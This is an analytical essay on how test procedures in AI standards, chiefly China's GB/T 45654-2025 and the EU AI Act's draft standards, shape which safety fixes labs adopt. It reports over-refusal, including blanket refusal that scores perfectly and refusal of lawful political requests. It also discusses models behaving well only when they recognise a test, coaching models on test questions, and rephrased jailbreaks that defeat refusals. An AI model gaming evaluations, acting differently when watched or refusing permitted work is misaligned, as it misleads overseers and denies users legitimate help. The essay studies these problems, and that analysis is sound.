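# How the test procedures written into AI technical standards shape the mitigations labs choose

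## What a test in a standard does, and how it can steer a safety fix

A technical standard is a document that sets out, for repeated use, how to make, run or check something. Standards exist for screw threads, cycle helmets and, more recently, how companies develop artificial intelligence. Many contain a test, which might involve dropping a helmet onto an anvil, or giving a chatbot a list of harmful requests and counting how many it goes along with.

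When a test result determines whether a product can go on sale, or whether a customer will buy it, the test also influences the product's design. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot gives dangerous instructions. It can retrain the model, add a filter, limit who has access, or pay people to review the outputs. These are mitigations, meaning changes to a product or its use that should lower a risk. They differ in cost, in how much harm they prevent, and in how much they change the test result, so the one with the best test result may not be the one that prevents the most harm.

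### Standards and where their force comes from

HZN, Croatia's national standards body, gives the usual definition of a standard as a document, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, the law on European standardisation, adds that compliance is "not compulsory" and lists test methods among the things a technical specification may lay down.

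The best-known international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Europe has three of its own, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Committees of experts draft the standards. The European committee for AI, JTC 21, draws its members from industry, academia and civil society, so companies can help write the tests their own products will face. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. A test in a "should" clause therefore has much less influence on what companies do.

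A voluntary standard can gain force in several ways, and in Europe the strongest is law. A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of the three bodies adopts at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that the product meets the legal requirements. Under *Article 40* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission describes the presumption as a shift in the burden of proof, since a public authority now has to disprove conformity. A provider (the organisation that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name) may use a different method, but then it has to defend that method point by point.

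Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets the requirements. Sometimes the provider carries it out alone, and sometimes an outside organisation, which EU law calls a notified body, has to take part. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows how a standard can decide between the two. A provider of a high-risk biometric system that fully applies the harmonised standards may assess itself. Without them, it needs a notified body. (The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.)

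Procurement and certification work without any such legal duty. A ministry can write a standard into a tender, and a private customer can ask for a certificate from an auditor. The certificate's value depends on the type of standard behind it. A product standard sets requirements for the product itself, such as a maximum error rate. A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation works, such as who is responsible for risks, what records it keeps and how it corrects mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, is a management-system standard, so a company can comply with it without its model reaching any particular score.

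### The choices inside a test protocol

A standard's test protocol specifies what the tester examines, which sample they use, the test conditions, and what counts as a pass. Each of these choices makes some mitigations look better than others.

The quantity a test measures can steer the choice of mitigation. A common measure for chatbots is the refusal rate, the share of test questions that a model declines to answer. If all the questions are harmful, a model can score well by refusing more of everything. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, repeats a warning that a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. Real models drift in that direction. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training brought two open models above 90% success at resisting harmful prompts, but their refusals of harmless prompts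 that look toxic passed 20%. A two-sided test, which fails a product both for letting harm through and for blocking legitimate use, removes the reward for blanket refusal and favours mitigations that can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones.

Where in the system the tester measures also affects which mitigation a lab chooses. A filter cannot improve the score on a test of the bare model, so that test favours retraining. A test through the product's public interface cannot distinguish a retrained model from an untouched one behind a filter, so it favours whichever is cheaper, often the filter. Neither test covers the people around the system. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a program that predicts equipment failure, where the real risk lies in how operators interpret the predictions and how false alarms affect their trust. Training the operators better might be the best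 mitigation, but it would not change an accuracy score.

The choice of test items matters just as much. A developer that can see the questions can train on them, sometimes by accident. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) cite OpenAI's disclosure that material from several benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training data. Held-out test items, which the developer cannot see beforehand, favour fixes that carry over to new cases, provided the items cover a wide range of prompts. The fine-tuned model in *PsychoSafe* did well on the kind of prompt it had trained on. But on 200 unsafe prompts from another collection, worded much like harmless ones, it refused 17.0%, down from 59.0% before fine-tuning. A held-out test confined to the training domain would have recorded only the improvement.

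Testing laboratories want fixed conditions so that the same product gets the same result each time. This is difficult with language models because the same input can produce different outputs. A tester can fix the random seed and the software versions, but Bisconti and Galisai point out that this often fails to reproduce the conditions of real deployment. Narrow, predictable conditions also encourage developers to tune a product for those conditions. In an extreme case, Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test and changed the car's behaviour while the test lasted. Bisconti and Galisai propose that laboratories vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how stable the result is. A fix that works for only one phrasing of a question would then produce unstable results.

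Who does the testing affects how much room there is to choose a favourable test. Under the Act's internal control procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation. A provider that also picks the test can pick one on which its existing safeguards do well. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue more broadly that companies that sell AI are also leading designers of AI evaluations, and that policymakers treat those evaluations as if they had the consensus and subject expertise behind a formal standard. Using an outside tester narrows the choice, though the provider may still pay for the work. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments to the Act, where the Commission's AI Office is responsible for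 a third-party assessment, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. The tester's level of access also matters, because a tester who sees only finished answers has to credit whatever improves them. A tester with what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls gray-box access, for instance to a model's written reasoning, has a better chance of noticing a superficial fix.

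A pass mark reduces a score to pass or fail, so a provider gains nothing from improvements that fall short of the mark or go beyond it. This favours the cheapest fix that passes. General AI standards have trouble setting a number, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. If the committee leaves the number to the provider, the provider may find it cheapest to set a modest target.

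Finally, tests differ in whether they are repeated after release. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) suggests why this matters for language models. Its experiment trained models to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe reply specific to the request. Learning the fixed refusal looked like learning the unrelated sentence, in that the model learned a stock output rather than how to respond to the content of the request. Such behaviour is easy to train in, and probably easy to overwrite when somebody fine-tunes the model later, yet it can pass a single test at launch. Repeat tests, or in-use testing (measurement under real conditions after approval or sale), favour fixes that last. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification and a plan for monitoring after release. However, Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026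 report in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found monitoring after deployment underdeveloped compared with testing before it.

### Why effort moves to the tested part

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

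This is too strong as a law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a score as the true goal plus a discrepancy and asks what happens as one selects for ever higher scores. Selection keeps helping if the true goal has the heavier tail, meaning it takes extreme values more often than the discrepancy does. As the discrepancy's tail grows heavier, selection becomes useless and then harmful. Choosing the top-scoring mitigation is therefore sensible if the available fixes differ mainly in how much harm they prevent, but if they differ mainly in how much the test overstates their benefit, it selects the fix with the most overstated score.

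*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a more exact economic account of where the effort goes. It starts from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the exam. The paper's model supports the critics' prediction under stated conditions.

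Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest case is a building contractor who divides his attention between two activities. Attention t₁ goes to things the client cannot measure, such as care over detail, and t₂ goes to something measurable, such as finishing on time. How burdensome the contractor finds the work depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, and he is willing to do a certain amount without a bonus. The client pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for measured performance. If α is above zero, only time spent on t₂ earns a bonus, so the contractor reduces t₁ to zero. If α is zero, he does not mind how he divides his time and will follow the client's wishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless when t₁ is zero, so the best contract has no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

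That last assumption does a lot of work, and it rarely holds for safety. A fix aimed at a test usually prevents some harm. The more useful result is a general formula for the case where one task is measurable and the other is not. The best reward for the measurable task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, C₁₂ is how much effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how steeply the cost of the unmeasured task rises. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should shrink. When work on one makes the other cheaper, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should grow.

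AI developers face both situations. Engineers who spend a month on the categories in a test can't spend that month on other categories. But a logging system built to pass a test may also make other failures easier to find. The analogy with wages is loose, since a test rewards reaching the pass mark rather than each improvement, and liability and reputation also give providers reasons to prevent harm that no test covers. Still, the model gives a good reason to ask what else the same engineers could have been doing.

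### Three responses to a test

The school example also shows the main ways to respond to a test. A teacher may improve her teaching overall, so that test scores rise along with untested skills. The safety equivalent is real risk reduction. She may instead drill the tested skills and neglect the rest, which breaks no rule. This corresponds to a test-specific fix, a mitigation that improves the test result much more than it lowers the risk in use. Or she may cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989. For a product, the classic form of cheating is a defeat device, which detects test conditions and changes the product's behaviour during the test.

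A lawful fix tailored to the test is a harder problem for standards writers than cheating, because there is nobody to prosecute. AI also makes the two harder to tell apart. Gasser and colleagues argue that models can adapt to test conditions without any human telling them to. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test works like a defeat device, but its engineers may not have intended this. Whether it counts as cheating depends on what the provider knew about the behaviour and what it did in response.

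An invented example shows how much a lawful choice can affect the harm a product causes. Suppose a product causes 100 units of harm a year. The test conditions represent 20 of those units, so the test's coverage (the share of real risk it represents) is 20%. To pass, the provider must cut the tested failures by 70%. It can afford only one of two fixes. Fix A removes 80% of the tested harm and 5% of the rest. Fix B removes 60% of both.

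| | Tested harm removed (of 20) | Untested harm removed (of 80) | All harm removed (of 100) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix A | 16 | 4 | 20 | Pass |
| Fix B | 12 | 48 | 60 | Fail |

The provider that chooses A has not been dishonest, but its product goes on sale with a residual risk (the risk that remains after mitigation) of 80 units, rather than the 40 it would have had with B.

Raising the pass mark would not help, because B already fails. Lowering it to 60% would let both fixes pass, and the lab would then choose on price. Coverage does matter, because with these figures A is the better fix only if the test represents more than about 73% of the harm. If the tester drew items evenly from the whole range of harm, A would score 20% and B 60%. Both would still miss the 70% mark, but the scores would correctly rank B above A.

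### How to tell whether a test changed a fix

In real cases nobody has the table, and a developer may have chosen its fix for reasons unrelated to the standard, so a claim that a test steered the choice needs evidence.

One kind of evidence that a test shaped a fix comes from comparing products before and after the test was introduced. It is more convincing when similar products not subject to the test stayed the same, since technology and public pressure change over the same years. Another kind is a gap between tested and untested conditions. If a product does much better on the tested items than on very similar untested ones, the fix is narrow, but that alone does not prove that a standard made it narrow. For example, the drop from 59.0% to 17.0% in *PsychoSafe* came from ordinary fine-tuning, with no standard involved.

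An internal email, a design review or court testimony may show that engineers weighed two fixes and chose the one that would pass the test. Such records are rare, and most come to light after something has gone wrong, so the known cases are skewed towards scandals. Even without such records, a narrow fix that appears soon after a new test, in exactly the place the test examines, is good evidence that the test influenced the choice.

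## China's generative AI standard: question banks, pass marks and refusal rates

Companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the public in China work under a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that sets numerical requirements for much of what it tests. The standard, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as voluntary, but a filing requirement gives it force. A company whose service could shape public opinion must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch, and the standard's introduction lists supporting this filing as one of its purposes. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which all sell the kind of product the standard covers, were among the organisations that drafted it.

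Much of the standard is censorship. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates "socialist core values", includes subversion of state power, separatism and harm to the national image as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. The other groups are discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals (including their health and privacy), and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. A single score therefore measures both how well a model protects users and how well it shields the Communist Party from criticism.

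### The protocol and its legal weight

The provider prepares a keyword library and three banks of test questions, labelled in the table as the content bank, the must-refuse bank and the must-answer bank.

| Material | Minimum size | What it covers | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries | 17 political and discrimination risks | none | none |
| Content bank | 2,000 questions | All 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
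| Must-refuse bank | 500 questions | The same 17 risks as the keywords | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Must-answer bank | 500 questions | Topics such as China's political system, history, ethnicity, gender and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

For the content bank, people check one sample of answers and software checks another. In each sample, at least 90% of answers must be acceptable, meaning they contain none of the 31 risks. The provider should update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly.

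Press accounts often merge these figures. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies to bypass the 2,000-question Chinese*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a 2,000-question exam. The standard requires each provider to assemble its own bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the 95% refusal mark applies to a different bank. The regulator may expect more than the minimum. The Journal reported in July 2024 that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*.

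Only part of the protocol is a requirement. The body of the standard sets the 90% mark. It also requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. The bank sizes, the samples and both refusal marks appear in an appendix labelled "for reference". The standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, put the same pass marks in a chapter of assessment requirements. The move to an appendix may change little in practice, because the 90% requirement refers to the appendix for its test method and the standard gives officials no other figures for refusals.

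### What each choice rewards

Because the provider builds the banks, it decides how much each risk counts. The appendix calls for at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. That accounts for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the provider can put the remaining 870 wherever its model does well. No risk has its own pass mark. In a bank of 2,000 with the minimum 20 questions on each of the 14 lesser risks, each of those risks makes up 1% of the total. A model could give an unacceptable answer to every question on nine of them, including health and privacy, and still average 91% if it did perfectly elsewhere. This is an extreme case, since a regulator who read the results by category would notice. But a month of engineering on political content will usually raise the score more than a month on privacy.

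The provider may also be able to train its model on the test questions. As one way to make a model safer, the standard suggests that the provider use a "safety risk test question bank" to optimise the model and then test it again. This bank has a different name from the three assessment banks, but no clause forbids them from sharing questions. The omission is strange, because the standard does separate annotators from reviewers and the training environment from the live one. A provider that trained on its must-refuse bank and then drew its 300 test questions from that bank would break no rule. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ from the old ones, and the provider chooses those too. Held-out test questions, which evaluators of general-purpose models use, would prevent this.

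The rule on raw output is better designed. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model puts out directly, before further processing, so filters should not count towards the 90%. The provider has to change the model itself, for instance by cleaning the training data or fine-tuning, and those changes remain when someone else downloads it.

Providers nevertheless rely heavily on filters. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 80 sensitive queries, each in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, to Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025. They intercepted the traffic between the services and the browser. The services blocked some questions on arrival, some at the search stage and some only after the model had begun to answer. Sometimes a nearly complete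 answer reached the user's computer before the service removed it from the screen, so the models were still producing text that providers did not want users to read. The models could still have met the 90% pass mark, since it allows one bad answer in ten and the researchers had picked queries likely to trigger censorship. A company that fears punishment for a single embarrassing answer will want a filter whatever its model scored, and the standard separately requires providers to screen what users type.

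The 5% limit on refusals means that a model must answer permitted questions as well as refuse prohibited ones. According to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, the CAC set the limit to stop chatbots from avoiding every political topic. The limit penalises blanket refusal, but the must-answer bank is largely about China's system, beliefs, history and heroes, and the content rules still apply to the answers. The safest reply is therefore the official line. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports this behaviour in three Chinese chatbots, which were each asked the same questions in simplified Chinese. When asked to compare Chinese and Western democracy, all three repeated the party's own phrases. The limit also has little effect outside the listed topics. A model that refused harmless questions about chemistry or computer security would not be penalised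 if the bank contained none.

The protocol does not require the provider to disguise or reword its questions. The assessor checks defences against malicious inputs by reading the provider's documents and logs. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four Chinese models on 538 plain questions and 8,877 altered versions, all in Chinese. Depending on the model, 0.93% to 3.35% of answers to the plain questions were unsafe, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% of answers to the altered ones. If only answers labelled unsafe counted as failures, all four models would clear a 90% pass mark on the plain questions and miss it on the altered ones. The labels came from the researchers' own safety policy, so these are not scores under the standard, but the wording of the questions clearly has a large effect on whether a model passes.

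### Passing by luck

A sample of 300 questions is small for a pass mark as fine as 95%. Suppose a model's true refusal rate on must-refuse questions is 94%, just below the mark. It passes if it answers no more than 15 of the 300. On average it will answer 18, but the number varies from sample to sample, and the binomial distribution gives a 27.9% chance of 15 or fewer. With two independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is

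1 − (1 − 0.279)² ≈ 48%

and with three attempts it is about 63%. GB/T 45654-2025 contains no limit on attempts and no duty to report the failed ones.

A good model can also fail by chance. One with a true refusal rate of 96% fails about 15% of the time. A provider would need 292 refusals out of 300, rather than the 285 required to pass, to show with 95% confidence that its model's true rate is at least 95%.

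The calculation assumes a very large bank. If the bank has only the minimum 500 questions and the model always responds to a question in the same way, a sample of 300 covers most of the bank, so chance matters less. A model that refuses 94% of that bank then passes about 17% of the time. A bigger sample would reduce the role of chance further, but it would not stop a provider from retraining the model between attempts on the exact questions it got wrong. That could turn a fail into a pass without changing how the model handles any other question.

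### How companies prepare

TC260's 2024 text let providers carry out the assessment themselves or hire an outside agency. The company's legal representative and the people in charge of safety and legal review had to sign any in-house report. The regulator then runs its own tests. The Financial Times reported in 2024, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, that officials put batches of questions to the models, many of them about political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. One company failed for reasons it found unclear, made adjustments and passed the second time. A provider that cannot see the regulator's questions has some reason to make fixes that generalise, but also to have its model refuse or deflect anything that looks risky.

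The CAC had filed 663 language models by 1 December 2025, according to *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026). A market has developed for help with filing. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, the writer posed as a student start-up that had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen model and contacted sellers on the shopping site Taobao. They quoted ¥15,000 to ¥80,000, or about $2,000 to $11,000, for a full generative AI filing. One seller promised to write the documents in 15 working days, estimated four months for the official review and offered a full refund if the filing failed. This seller left improving the model to the customer and offered only paperwork, which can get a product to market without making it safer.

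Subsidies can cover the fee. Many Chinese cities and districts offer subsidies that require filing, some worth hundreds of thousands of yuan or more, although filing alone is rarely enough to get the money.

Other firms work on the model itself. The Wall Street Journal, in the report that Telecom Live summarised, compared some agencies to test-preparation services that help companies train chatbots for the official test. If they drill the model on likely questions, the fix is specific to the test, but nobody has published measurements of a model before and after such coaching. Larger safety firms combine compliance help with other services. ChinaTalk describes RealAI as offering adversarial testing and monitoring after launch as well as help with filing, while BotSmart bundles compliance with tests of "ideological alignment". The AI developer Zhipu has used NetEase's services to check for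 dangerous capabilities, which the standard's protocol does not cover. The standard lists RealAI and a NetEase subsidiary among its drafting organisations.

### How the models behave

Several studies have found that Chinese models refuse political questions more often than foreign ones. Desmarais (2026), in *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*, reported one such comparison, published in *PNAS Nexus*. The gap could come from general caution rather than caution about politics in particular, and a more careful design separates the two.

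Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models: four from China (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four from the United States, and two smaller ones with downloadable weights. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, each in three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government, so the same petition might concern Beijing, Washington or an invented town. In English, the four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about a fictional place. The American models refused 22.9%, 0.0% and 0.3%, respectively.

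The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests that involved organising people and 32.6% of those that only expressed a view. They also refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government, and 42% of requests that criticised the government without any organising. When the researchers asked the models only to classify such criticism, the three that completed the task labelled it non-mobilising in 95.2% of cases. The models therefore refused criticism even though they could tell it apart from organising.

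These results fit badly with the standard's wording, under which a model should answer everything except obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to draw out illegal content. If a must-answer bank consisted of plain criticism like this, the models would exceed the 5% refusal limit many times over. A provider avoids the problem by leaving such questions out, which the list of required topics allows.

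The language of the test also matters. The gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English. This is partly because the models more often declined by deflecting, for example by pointing the user to official channels. They deflected in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% in English. The standard does not define refusal, so an assessor could count a deflection as an answer. A model could then stay under the 5% limit by deflecting, without helping the user.

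Cui and colleagues ran a test closer to the official one. They put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models and had three AI judges, calibrated with feedback from legal experts, mark the answers against the 2024 text. On a separate set of 249 answers, the judges agreed with the majority of three experts 98.8% of the time. Five of the 11 non-Chinese models met the compliance threshold. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3% and GPT-5.1 95.7%, compared with 98.0% for Qwen3 and 91.6% for GLM-4.7. An older Chinese model, Yi-34B, scored 73.2%. Some of the high scorers achieved their results partly by refusing borderline questions.

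A foreign model can evidently reach the pass mark without any Chinese filing, which suggests that tailored fixes aren't the only way to pass. But the Chinese models' lead was widest on constitutional questions and socialist core values and narrow on commercial violations, as one would expect if the rules had influenced where their developers put their effort. Both results are harder to interpret because Cui and colleagues took 2,100 of the questions from a public collection that any developer could have trained on. The collection came from Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the standard.

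Neither study isolates the effect of the standard. Both compare models that differ in age, training data and company policy as well as in the rules their makers face, and neither compares the same model before and after the test was introduced. Liu and colleagues state that their design cannot identify a causal effect of regulation. Training data alone can shift political answers. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment, involving no compliance test, on Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. After further training on 6,400 state-scripted news examples, the model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. China's censorship laws are also much older than its AI standard, and a company that feared them would probably have trained its model to avoid politics even without the standard.

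### Passing the test and being safer

Woo (2025) reported in a Wall Street Journal article, *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, that researchers outside China find Chinese chatbots safer by some measures. They produce less violence and pornography and are less likely to steer users towards self-harm. All of these harms are among the standard's 31 risks. The article also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on tests in which Chinese chatbots were easier to trick than American ones when users wrote in English. Liu and colleagues similarly found that, for political requests, an automated search for new phrasings got the Chinese models to comply with 74.5% of the English requests they had first refused. A high refusal rate on plain questions is therefore weak evidence that a determined user will fail to get an answer.

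For political content, a higher score often means only more effective censorship. A model that refuses to help someone with a lawful petition in Shanghai lowers a risk to the government but leaves that person worse off. Anyone using pass rates under this standard to measure safety would first have to exclude the political questions, and the protocol doesn't produce the separate score needed to do that.

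The test barely covers other dangers. The 2024 text included an instruction for providers to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard omits this instruction, although a catch-all category for illegal content might cover some of it. The committee still addresses such dangers elsewhere. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a framework the committee published in September 2025, which covers loss of control over AI and the abuse of open-source models. But the framework has no pass mark, so it gives companies little reason to move engineers away from the 31 risks. ChinaTalk notes that regulators have responded little to weak results from leading Chinese developers on tests of such dangers.

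Outsiders can rarely check any of this against the companies' own results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covering 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have run many more tests in private, as the filing process would suggest.

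In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun work on their own safety benchmark, which addresses data leaks, false answers and other problems. Providers will find it much harder to pass by training on the test if they neither write its questions nor see them in advance.

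## The European standards for high-risk AI: providers set their own pass marks

The main European draft on AI risk leaves pass marks to the provider, the company that sells the high-risk system, whereas China's standard sets them in numbers. The provider decides how much risk is acceptable, plans its own tests, sets limits for the results and keeps records showing that the system met them. These decisions also determine which safety fixes are worth paying for.

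The EU's AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk because of how they are used. Some are standalone, such as software for hiring or lending, and others are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

### The standards and their timetable

The joint committee JTC 21 is writing a family of standards for these systems at the Commission's request. "EN" before a number marks an adopted European standard, and "prEN" marks a draft. The dates below come from four CEN catalogue entries: *Artificial intelligence* (2026) for quality management, *AI Risk Management* for risk, *Artificial intelligence* for cybersecurity, and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for logging. A further draft, prEN 18283, covers bias.

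| Standard | Subject | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approval vote closed 11 June; publication due 4 August |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Out for comment from 7 May; publication due 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Out for comment from 7 May; publication due January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Out for comment from 28 May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In preparation |

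The committee has been rearranging the 18229 series. The May draft on risk still lists part 1 as "Logging, transparency and human oversight", while the catalogue now lists it as "Logging".

Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286 as published, but the standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it. In June the catalogue still marked EN 18286 "Not Harmonized".

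The risk management draft is further from completion. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finished a version in December and sent it to the Commission before opening it to public comment. The comment period in Germany ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Some of those comments may not affect the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an emergency measure that allows a draft to skip the formal vote if it does well at the comment stage. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. EN 18286 still went to a vote despite this measure.

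Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 accommodates the delay by postponing the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, Cuatrecasas gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review describes it as the first substantive amendment to the AI Act. If CEN keeps to its plan, providers of stand-alone systems will have the risk management standard for about eight months before their duties begin, and the Commission will need some of that time for its review.

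Nobody has data yet on whether these standards reduce harm, because the duties they support don't apply yet. We can still examine which fixes the texts would reward.

### From hazard to residual risk

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, describes a process that runs for as long as the system exists. Management first has to adopt a policy for deciding when a risk is acceptable. The provider then writes down the system's intended purpose and the ways people might foreseeably misuse it, and looks for hazards.

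CEN defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. An interference counts even if the person loses nothing material or never finds out. For software that ranks job applications, the hazard might be a model that marks people down for gaps in employment. The harm occurs when an employer uses the model and so discriminates against an applicant who took parental leave.

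Next the provider estimates each risk by combining the probability of the harm with its severity. Under a note to its definition, severity need not be a number, so a provider can use grades such as "minor" and "serious". The provider then compares the estimate with its acceptability criteria.

The outcome of the process depends mostly on those criteria, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and instead requires the provider to establish its own objective criteria. The draft defines an acceptable risk as one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", but the provider has to turn those values into a rule. An objective criterion can still be lenient. For example, "No more than 30% of qualified applicants rejected" is clear and easy to check. Two annexes give guidance on evidence for the criteria and on interference with fundamental rights,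 but both are informative, meaning that they add no requirements.

Next, the provider writes a test plan that sets out the objectives, means and schedule, and puts it in its risk management file. The definitions also leave the provider plenty of room here, since a "test item" can be a design specification or a user guide as well as a piece of software. The clause on testing takes up about three of the draft's 71 pages, compared with 15 for the definitions.

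The October 2025 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* requires the provider's test plans to suit the intended purpose, be reproducible and include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The provider chooses the limits. Article 9 of the AI Act requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, so a company can't lawfully run the final test, see a score of 84% and then set the pass mark at 80%. But it can run informal tests first and set a threshold that it already knows the system will meet.

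Some testing may take place in real-world conditions, which the draft defines as temporary testing in the intended setting, outside a laboratory or simulation. An employer might, for example, use the hiring tool on live vacancies while recruiters check its decisions. The Act permits such testing but does not generally require it, so a provider that expects a poor result has a reason to test only in the laboratory.

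If a risk is too high, the provider adds controls and verifies that they work. The provider itself then judges the remaining risk, first for each hazard and then for the whole system, taking account of the "state of the art". The draft defines this as generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. After release, the provider collects information from the system's use and acts on what it learns.

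### Two providers following the same text

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each sell a tool that ranks job applications. The Act treats such tools as high-risk but lets their providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Both identify the same hazard, a model that penalises gaps in employment.

Alder grades the harm as minor because a recruiter makes the final decision. It sets the pass mark at 90% agreement with past recruiters' decisions on old applications. The tool scores 88%. Alder raises the cut-off for shortlisting, which brings the score to 92%, and adds a paragraph to the instructions advising recruiters to look again at CVs with gaps.

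Birch grades the harm as serious, reasoning that recruiters seldom open the applications at the bottom of a ranking. It copies 1,000 applications with gaps, removing the gap from each copy but keeping the total years of experience the same. Its pass mark allows the tool to treat the original and the copy differently in no more than 2% of pairs, but the tool does so in 9%. Birch retrains the model without employment dates, which lowers the figure to 1%, and then runs a trial in which an employer's recruiters read a random sample of the rejected applications.

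Each company has a list of hazards, an estimate, a measurable criterion, a test plan and a passing result, but only Birch has done much about the hazard. Alder's test would even count against Birch's fix. If past recruiters disliked gaps, a model that ignores gaps will disagree with them more often, and its agreement rate could fall below 90%.

Alder has arguably applied the standard badly, because its test doesn't measure the hazard it identified. A competent reviewer would object, but with no notified body involved, the reviewer is likely to be somebody at Alder. An outsider might see the file only if a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products after sale, asks for it.

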